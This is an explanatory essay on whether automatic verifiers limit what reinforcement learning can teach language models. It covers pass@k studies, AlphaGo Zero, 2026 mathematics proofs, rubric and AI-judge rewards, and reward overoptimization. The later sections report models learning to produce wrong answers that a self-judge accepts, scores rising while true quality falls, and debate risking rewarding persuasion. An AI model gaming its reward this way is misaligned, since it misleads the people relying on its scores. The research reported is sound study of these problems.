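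Amodei's argument is an analogy with pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at predicting one kind of text didn't help much with others. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way. Laboratories started with competition mathematics, added code, and are now adding many other tasks. Amodei says they aren't trying to cover every skill, just as developers don't try to cover every sentence in pretraining.

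This is plausible because a model that practises long mathematics problems may learn to break a task into parts, check its own work and abandon a failing approach, and none of these habits is specific to mathematics. If a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, it will complete a five-step task without a mistake 77% of the time, but a 50-step task only 8% of the time. If better habits raise the figure for each step to 99%, the chances become 95% and about 60%. A small general improvement could therefore make a large difference to a long market analysis, if the habits do help with market analysis.

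Even inefficient carry-over could matter. If a model learned a tenth as much about weighing evidence from a mathematics problem as from direct practice, a developer could make up the difference with ten times as many problems, because a program can score them cheaply. This wouldn't work if the benefit stopped growing after the first few thousand problems, or if the model learned nothing from mathematics about the part of judgment that matters.

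*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei, but expects models to do less well outside the tasks they trained on. It adds that more is verifiable than people think, if you count the components of a task. Amodei's examples of things that are hard to verify include a mission to Mars. A simulator can check the trajectory, and engineers can test the heat shield, but verifying the components doesn't settle whether the mission is worth its cost or which risks the crew should accept.

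Amodei has doubts too, though he gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". His one fundamental uncertainty is about tasks that can't be verified, such as the Mars mission, writing a novel, or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. If his forecast is wrong, he expects models to master everything verifiable and only part of the rest. He runs a company that sells these models, and he offered no measurements in this exchange. Among published tests, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics carries over to other tasks better than imitating worked solutions does. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that earlier work had mostly tested models on the same domains they were trained on.

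### Sharpening what pretraining supplied

Some researchers doubt even the claim that looks safest in the verifier-limit view, that an automatic verifier can take a model past the best people. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already has. It compares the process to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics of the same car. The best teams gain more during a season than they do from one chassis to the next.

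The essay's main evidence is how little data reinforcement learning needs. Developers once tried to teach models mathematics with up to 14.3 million worked examples. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems then did far better. The essay argues that for so little practice to produce such a large gain, the model must already have had most of the ability.

A rough calculation supports the same point. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information. The 5.3 million scored answers in DeepSeek's run therefore carried at most about 660 kilobytes, roughly the text of one long novel, while pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

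A program can learn a great deal from sparse scores, but only if it sometimes succeeds. AlphaGo Zero learned superhuman Go from wins and losses, without any human games. It could do this because every game of Go has a winner, so even games between two players making random moves gave it something to learn from. A language model that started from random text would never prove a theorem, so it would have no successes to learn from.

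*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) states the strongest version of the view. It concludes that the base model already produces the trained model's lines of reasoning some of the time, and that the base model's abilities set an upper bound on the trained model's. It makes an exception for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers and can gain reasoning it lacked.

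If that is right, a verifier determines where developers can make a model reliable, but new knowledge comes from somewhere else. Reliability can still be valuable. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is nearly useless to someone who can't check the attempts, but very useful if it succeeds every time. Still, the surest way to improve a model's judgment, in ethics as much as in mathematics, would be to improve its pretraining. Pachocki comes close to this view when he describes other methods as harnessing what a model learns from prediction.

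Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a different lesson from OpenAI's own figures. They show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A proponent of elicitation can answer that GPT-4's base model already had the abilities that this later work brought out. But that answer would fit almost any result. The Interconnects essay acknowledges that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and says it is often safer to assume that the model met it in pretraining. Testing the elicitation view requires stating in advance how many attempts a base model gets before its failures count as a lack of ability.

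### The limits of predicting people

On the verifier-limit view, whatever reinforcement learning can't teach has to come mostly from pretraining, if it can be learned at all. Silver and Sutton think that imitating people probably can't, by itself, produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas. They suggest that a system that learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one that learned from the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. Without testing its ideas against the world in this way, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

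A more technical argument supports the same conclusion. People wrote most pretraining text, and none of it shows a superhuman strategist at work, so a model that matched the text perfectly would write like those people, mistakes included. Improving the match could even do harm. A small child who says "goed" has learned a rule and applies it more widely than adults do, and hearing more adult speech removes the error. A model might likewise extend a good idea beyond its data for a while, then stop doing so as its predictions get more accurate.

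Suppose a base model had somehow inferred a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Given the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", it should still predict "not yet known", because real documents are far more likely to continue that way. Presenting the words as part of a medical textbook from 2060 doesn't help much, since a text like that is probably science fiction today. A more detailed prompt might work, but writing it might require almost enough knowledge to find the cure without the model. Training the model to answer questions doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then predicts what a helpful answerer would say, and such an answerer wouldn't know the cure.

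Text also leaves many causes uncertain. If people who take a vitamin live longer, the vitamin may help them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. When the written record fits both explanations, even a perfect reasoner should remain unsure. Researchers can run a trial to find out, but a model in pretraining can learn only from reports of trials that people have already run.

Pretraining may still take a model beyond human judgment. The training text as a whole contains more than any one of its authors knew, and a model that has read all of medicine and all of materials science might connect two findings that no specialist has seen together. Much of the text also records events, and predicting the next line of an election report takes some understanding of elections as well as of pundits' opinions about them. Current models may therefore contain discoveries that they don't express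 because people would be unlikely to write them. It is uncertain how many such discoveries they contain and whether anyone could extract them.

The argument also depends on what training data exists. A model that learned to predict the work of a superhuman strategist could become one, but someone would have to produce that work first. Reinforcement learning could produce it if the score were good enough, but strategy has no automatic verifier to supply such a score.

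This argument is hard to combine with the strongest form of the elicitation view. If later training adds nothing to the base model, and the base model holds nothing beyond what people know, then no language model should ever exceed human knowledge. Yet Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who wants to keep both claims could say that a proof consists of small steps, each of which a mathematician might have written, and that the achievement was searching for the right combination with a checker's help. A judgment about foreign policy may not break up into such steps, and no checker would recognise the right combination.

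### What each view predicts

Most of the dispute is about four factual questions. Where a program can check the answers, does reinforcement learning produce abilities that the base model wouldn't show even with many attempts? Where no program can check them, can a substitute reward keep improving a model after it surpasses the people or AI systems whose judgment the reward relies on? How much does training on tasks a program can check improve a model at tasks it can't? And does a base model contain better-than-human judgment that people could draw out? Nobody has to choose just one view, since a developer could build better rewards and also hope that gains on checkable tasks carry over to others.

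| View | New abilities with a verifier? | Progress past the judge without one? | Strong carry-over? | Better-than-human judgment in the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers set the limit | Yes | Little | Little | Mostly here, if it exists at all |
| Developers can build rewards for almost any task | Yes | Yes, by using consequences or the ease of judging | No firm prediction | Not needed |
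| Reasoning carries over | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |
| Training sharpens what pretraining supplied | Few or none | Only as far as the base model can sometimes go | Only for skills the base model has | Yes, if trained models ever show it |
| Predicting people yields little beyond them | Yes, where models surpass people | Only through contact with the world | Possible | Little |

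## Does reinforcement learning add abilities where checking is reliable?

Supporters of the verifier-limit view assume that reinforcement learning can surpass people when it has an automatic verifier. Hardly anyone disputes this for board games, but people still argue about it for language models, partly because they disagree about what counts as a new ability.

### Learning from the rules of a game

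The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo started by imitating human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

The program combined a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, the search used these estimates to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, then produced its own move probabilities. These were usually better than the network's because they drew on the simulated continuations. The program played both sides in this way until the game ended, then scored the result as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

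Training moved the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and its predictions of the winner towards the actual result. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 40%, the network would give that move slightly more than 10% the next time. Training minimized (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters, where z is the result, v is the network's prediction of it, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network gave each move. A better network improved the search, which then gave the network better targets.

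After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. DeepMind also trained a copy of the network on human experts' games. The copy predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of training.

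AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi and Go, with only the rules changed. It played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined for years, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips.

The rules were enough because they determined both who had won and what position followed from any move, so they served as a verifier and as a perfect simulator for the search. Self-play also kept the difficulty right, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half the time. Mathematics problems don't get harder as the model improves, so somebody has to keep supplying harder ones.

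AlphaGo Zero had no pretraining, so reinforcement learning could not have been eliciting abilities it already had. Its skill at Go came from the rules, the search and its own games. It was superhuman only when it could also look ahead during play. Without search, the trained network was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. Language models that reason for longer before answering similarly get some of their strength from computation during use.

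### How many attempts should the base model get?

One way to find out what reinforcement learning has added to a language model is to give the base model many attempts at a problem and see whether it ever succeeds.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

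pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4%. Researchers don't know the exact chance, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random k of the n include at least one correct attempt, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). For a whole benchmark, they average this over the problems.

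Averages can hide a trade. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training raises the 30% to 90%, but the 2% falls to zero. The average scores would be:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as good as the base model for someone who wants one answer, but the base model is twice as good for someone who can make 256 attempts and check them all.

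Real models show the same pattern. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a team at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart.

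The same result held in programming and in mathematics with pictures. The programming result is harder to attribute to lucky guesses, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test. However, the programming comparison used starting models that had already had some training after pretraining, so this part of the study doesn't show what a pure base model can do.

In one training run that the Tsinghua team followed, the share of training problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts kept falling. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The trained model's answers were also fairly typical for the base model, judging by the probability the base model assigned to them, though the team tested this on only two problems.

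The measure can detect new ability. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model however many attempts each was given. In the experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning did not keep such a lead at every number of attempts. Reinforcement learning also left much of the base model's ability unused. With each of the six training algorithms tested, one attempt by the trained model scored more than 40 percentage points below 256 attempts by the base model.

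### Right answers for the wrong reasons

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once, and a language model can guess much better than that. So a base model that gets a problem right once in a thousand attempts may have guessed the answer without valid reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They used a small language model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it called DAPO, which the Tsinghua team had also tested. The base model overtook DAPO when only the answer had to be right, but DAPO was ahead at every number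 of attempts up to 1,024 when the reasoning had to be right too.

The Tsinghua team had anticipated this problem and read some of the reasoning themselves. Of the 25 school word problems that the base model got right on fewer than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one attempt with correct reasoning. On the hardest AIME problems, the same was true of five out of six, and a seventh was too unclear to judge. This is real evidence that the base model could sometimes reason its way to hard answers, but six problems are too few to show what happens over a whole benchmark.

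The AI judge has weaknesses too, and excessive strictness could explain DAPO's lead. The judge was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and had to reject incomplete reasoning as well as wrong reasoning, so it might fail a base model for skipping obvious steps. Leniency can't easily explain the lead, because it would help the base model at large k by letting more lucky guesses pass. A fair test would need people to grade a large sample without knowing which model wrote each answer.

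Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only right answers can improve a model's reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and these get the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. The average score is then 0.26. In a large group, GRPO gives the sound attempts an average advantage of about +1.46 and the unsound ones about −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

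This answers the worry that outcome rewards teach lucky guessing, but it doesn't show that training creates new reasoning. In the example, the model already reasons soundly a fifth of the time. If it never did, there would be no sound reasoning to reinforce, and the theorem would give no reason to expect any to appear. The proof is therefore consistent with the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens what pretraining supplied.

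### New abilities from old steps

A better argument for new ability is that hard problems have many steps, so improving at each step can greatly raise the chance of solving the whole problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model gets all five right with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the chance for each step to 70%, the chance for the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but before training it almost never solved the whole problem.

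One experiment tested this with four made-up algebra systems that the models couldn't have met in pretraining, including a disguised version of ordinary arithmetic and one built on the moves of a Rubik's cube. The models trained with GRPO on 12,800 single-operation problems, with exact checking of the answers. They then tried 800 problems that needed two to five operations, which training had never rewarded. After training, they regularly solved some problems that they had earlier failed in all 128 attempts. A model's success rate on a longer problem correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96.

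Whether this counts as new ability depends on the threshold for saying a model can't solve a problem. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it succeeds on fewer than about 2.3% of attempts, roughly the highest rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row. By that standard, a problem with a 2% success rate is beyond the model, even though 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. The Tsinghua team would say the base model can solve it. The result also depends on the number of attempts in the five-step example, where a model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024.

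The disagreement matters less as problems get longer. On a 20-step problem, a base model with a 30% chance of getting each step right succeeds about once in 29 billion attempts and needs about 20 billion for an even chance of one success. At 70% per step, a model succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so a thousand attempts will more likely than not include a success. The Tsinghua team themselves point out that random typing would also produce the proof with enough tries, so beyond some number of tries, a success is no longer evidence that the base model already had the ability.

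This result supports much of the verifier-limit view. Training with a verifier on short problems that the model solves fairly often can improve individual steps, and those steps can combine into solutions that nobody could have sampled from the base model. GRPO therefore doesn't need a direct training signal from the hardest problems. The experiment doesn't show whether training can produce a new kind of step, because the long test problems only chained together operations that the models had practised.

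While learning composition, some of the models also got worse at particular skills, including some of the single operations they had been practising, even though their average score rose. Training maximizes the average reward, so a model can lose a rare skill if that helps with a common one. Wang and colleagues think this explains the Tsinghua result, because training pushes the model towards certain success on some problems and certain failure on others, as in the two-problem example.

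### Longer training and its price

Most of these experiments were short. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and the Tsinghua team trained one of its programming models for 832, compared with 10,400 in DeepSeek's run. According to Wen and colleagues, a group led by Liu suspected that the models in the early experiments hadn't trained long enough to explore, which could explain their results. The group also noted that those experiments often used a single domain such as mathematics. Liu's group saw new patterns of reasoning after training, although its model still lost some coverage as measured by pass@k. Also in 2025, Chen's team reported a model that did better than its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. The Tsinghua team had left open whether more training would take a model past its base. These results suggest that it sometimes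 can, but they are mixed and come from small and medium-sized models.

Longer training also takes a lot of computation. OpenAI published charts showing how AIME scores rose with computation for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much to answer the problems raised it from about 20% to 80%. The training curve is about half as steep, so getting from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation. Later figures for OpenAI's o3 fit this estimate. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in training computation raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

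At that rate, large gains soon require impractical amounts of computation. The jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pretraining computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that using about 1,000 times more computation at answer time gives a gain equivalent to one such jump. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so it would need about 1,000,000 times more computation to match one jump. The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total because they started from about 1% of the computation used for pretraining. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 seems to have used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from that level multiplies the computation for the whole training run by about 5.5.

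This argument is based on a few charts that lack most of the numbers on their axes, and it holds only if laboratories don't find better methods. In late 2025 it gave reason to expect slower progress. Progress was faster in 2026, but pretraining also improved much faster than before, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning became more efficient.

Much of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to come from models learning to use long reasoning productively. In one early comparison, the trained model's reasoning was about 30 times as long as its base model's. One attempt by such a model can use as much compute as 30 attempts by its base model, but pass@k counts each as a single attempt, which makes the trained model look better at small k than it would at equal compute. However, within a long attempt the model can notice a mistake and build on what it has already worked out, which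 it can't do across 30 separate short attempts.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Open problems, unlike AIME questions, can show whether a model exceeds human knowledge. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems and says the closest parallel to mathematicians' shock is what Go professionals experienced after AlphaGo.

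The most famous case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which was checked about as strictly as any result could be. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that volunteers confirmed within a day: the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Two of the proof checkers they used have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

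OpenAI's results of October 2026 are better evidence than Alpöge's of what a model can do by itself. Alpöge brought years of expertise to the work and steered Claude towards the right setting. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of the success reflects skill with AI systems and how much reflects better models and more computation. By contrast, OpenAI said that most of its results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

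Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, of which 372 had results. Of those 372, the model solved 63% in full and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on the company's ChatGPT Pro service, which they very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. A model given "one prompt" can therefore try and abandon a great many approaches, because it may use several million tokens.

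In terms of pass@k, these are successes at a very small k on problems that specialists had failed to solve. They are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing to a base model. Solving an open problem takes far more than five steps, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that a base model that is mediocre at each step would hardly ever complete them all. The successes don't disprove the claim, though, because the newest base models may already be very good at each step, and nobody outside the laboratories has been able to try them on the same problems.

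One of OpenAI's results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that still has most of its consequences. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but it didn't, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The article quotes the number theorist Alexander Dunn calling the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This is what you would expect if models exceed people mainly by combining known steps better and for longer. The proof is still an advance on human knowledge, because mathematicians had access to all of those ideas and failed to put them together.

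The claimed proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, may use an existing tool in a new way. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the argument is adapted from a method that already worked for a related problem about curves. That method relies on counting how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point, which has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, which were already known. It is too early to say whether this use of them is new, because people are still working out what the proof does. Two days after the announcement, a guide by Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, was 265 pages long, and the main inequality still depended on thirteen statements that the guide didn't prove.

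### Two different jobs for a verifier

Some commentators see the Riemann result as direct evidence that verifiers are what matter. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He may well be right, but the proof alone doesn't establish this, because a verifier can serve two different purposes.

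During training, a verifier scores millions of attempts, and the scores change the model. After a discovery, people use a verifier to decide whether to believe a result, and this doesn't change the model. Volunteers used Lean this way when they checked Alpöge's files. The check would have come out the same if Claude had learned all its mathematics from textbooks, or if a person had written the proof by hand.

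A model can also use a checker while it works, submitting a draft, reading the error messages and repairing the draft without any change to its parameters. Producing 17 million lines of working Lean presumably involves a lot of this. The checker makes even a low success rate useful, because it can pick out the one good attempt. Pass@k at large k is therefore a much more practical measure in formal mathematics than in giving advice.

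OpenAI's release suggests that the model doesn't need a checker at every step. Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The others were written in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can fully verify. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Experts can't read hundreds of papers in four days, so more errors may have come to light since. But if most of the prose proofs are correct, the model has learned to judge arguments well enough to do without Lean much of the time.

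How it learned to do that is not public. DeepSeek published its training recipe, and Google DeepMind has described how AlphaProof trained with a proof checker, so we know that a verifier shaped those models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to "an internal frontier model" but doesn't describe its training. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Anthropic hasn't published a recipe for Claude either. Both companies very probably used RLVR on mathematics and code, as the rest of the industry does, but they may also have used AI judges to score written proofs. If so, the success would be partly due to substitute rewards.

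To find out how much the verifier contributed, the companies could give the base model behind one of these systems the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computation, then let Lean or expert readers pick out any correct proofs. If the base model solved most of the 372, reinforcement learning would mainly have reduced the number of attempts needed. If it solved almost none, training would have added something that no practical amount of sampling could replace.

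## How good must a reward be when no automatic verifier exists?

Nobody can write a program that recognises a good short story or sound medical advice, so a developer who wants to train a model on such tasks needs a substitute reward. Every substitute makes mistakes, and how often it makes them matters less than whether the model can learn to produce answers that cause them.

### How the substitutes work

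A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It starts as an ordinary language model, and the developer replaces the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a single number as the answer's score. The reward model usually stays fixed while another language model trains to get high scores from it, so nobody corrects its scores for kinds of answers that people never compared.

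An AI judge is a language model instructed to rate an answer to a question from 1 to 10. The developer uses the rating as the reward. Some judges write out their reasoning first, and some also receive a reference answer.

A rubric is a checklist of what the judge should look for. Gunjal and colleagues, whose checklists for individual questions came up earlier, tried two ways of turning a checklist into a reward. Either the judge marks each item separately and a formula combines the marks using fixed weights, or the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall rating. The overall rating worked better, and they suggest that fixed weights can be brittle.

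In self-judging, the model or a frozen copy of it supplies the reward. The simplest version is a majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that reached it.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and each points out flaws in the other's case. A judge, who may know less than either model, picks the winner, who gets the reward. The judge only has to confirm flaws that the opponent has already found. But if the judge can't tell a real flaw from a convincing false one, training will reward persuasion. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites an encouraging result from a related method, in which models trained to convince a weaker checker wrote reasoning that people found easier to check.

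### What training on them has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. Training with their best checklist method produced scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on ratings an AI judge gave without a checklist. In a similar experiment with science questions, the advantage was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with known answers.

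They also ran a smaller experiment to compare sources of reward, training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's unaided rating | 23.9% |
| An AI judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A checklist that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
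| A checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A checklist that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI's checklists gave about two thirds of the best method's advantage over unaided ratings, even without a reference answer. So breaking the judgment into parts seems to help by itself, although stronger models than the one in training wrote the checklists and may have passed on some of their knowledge. Imitation did worst, which fits the idea that judging is easier to learn than doing. But these results can't show that a model exceeds doctors, because the score measures how well an answer meets criteria that doctors wrote.

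Rubrics can also work alongside a verifier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study that used automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

A substitute reward can stay useful for longer if new criteria are added during training, as creative-writing experiments by Motwani and colleagues show. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a fixed rubric. Its win rate against the original model on a fiction benchmark levelled off at 55% to 65%, although the reward kept rising. With their own method, which adds a new criterion every 100 steps, the win rate was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached about 74%.

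They settled on 100 steps by training models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. They therefore introduce a new criterion at about the point where further training on the old one would start to lower overall quality.

AI judges supplied most of these scores, so the human readers' judgments are more convincing. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they preferred the trained model about 70% of the time. The trained model still usually lost to larger models from the same family, but less often than before. Its win rate against the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 1.8% to 27.9%.

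The method also worked for health advice. It improved the HealthBench score by 14.6% using 13 general criteria, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. On the questions where several doctors had confirmed the grading criteria, the gains were 25.4% and 7.5%. But the researchers based their 13 criteria on HealthBench's own rubrics, so the model trained on something close to the test's marking scheme.

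Self-judging can match a real verifier on puzzles if the judge's instructions are good enough. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, with a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. With three of the four sets of instructions they tried, the model found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its real performance suffered. With the most explicit set, it improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked the arithmetic.

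### Why the score can rise while quality falls

Overoptimization means training or selecting so hard against an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is hard to measure on tasks without an automatic verifier because nobody has a record of true quality to compare with the score.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimized language models against the smaller reward models. As optimization continued, the smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell.

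When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of about ln n − 1. The coefficient α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and would fall back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues found the formula with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

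For reinforcement learning, the true score followed d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't make it overoptimize sooner. That is mildly reassuring for training a strong model with a weaker judge, although only two sizes were compared.

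Ordinary random noise can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and both vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average, and the other point is noise. An answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better. The score exaggerates improvements, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the noise must have a different shape, with occasional very large errors, or the reward model must be systematically wrong about the answers it scores highest.

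Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Setting K well below log M leaves some improvement unused, and setting it well above log M lets training optimize against details that the comparisons don't support.

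The rule implies steeply diminishing returns. To double the gain, log M must be four times as large, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The proof assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, which is too pessimistic for a reward model that can generalize. But the rule also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Those experiments again used a large reward model, rather than people, as the standard of truth.

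### What a judge's accuracy is worth

In the simple model from *Proof-Carrying Cognition* described earlier, a judge whose scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality gets ρ times a perfect judge's gain from picking the best of N answers. The proof is short. Measured in standard deviations, an answer's true quality G can be written as

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where P is the judge's score and Z is everything about quality that the score misses. The judge picks the answer with the highest P without knowing Z, so the chosen answer's Z is zero on average. Its expected quality is therefore ρ times the highest score.

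For example, the best of 16 answers is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets half of that, or 0.88. To get the full 1.77, this judge's top-scoring answer has to score 3.53 standard deviations above the mean, and it takes roughly 2,800 candidates to expect a score that high. That is about 175 times as many as a perfect judge needs. The paper's formula for very large N, N^(1/ρ²), gives 16⁴, or 65,536, which is far too many here. The formula assumes that the best of N is √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which for 16 answers gives 2.35 instead of 1.77.

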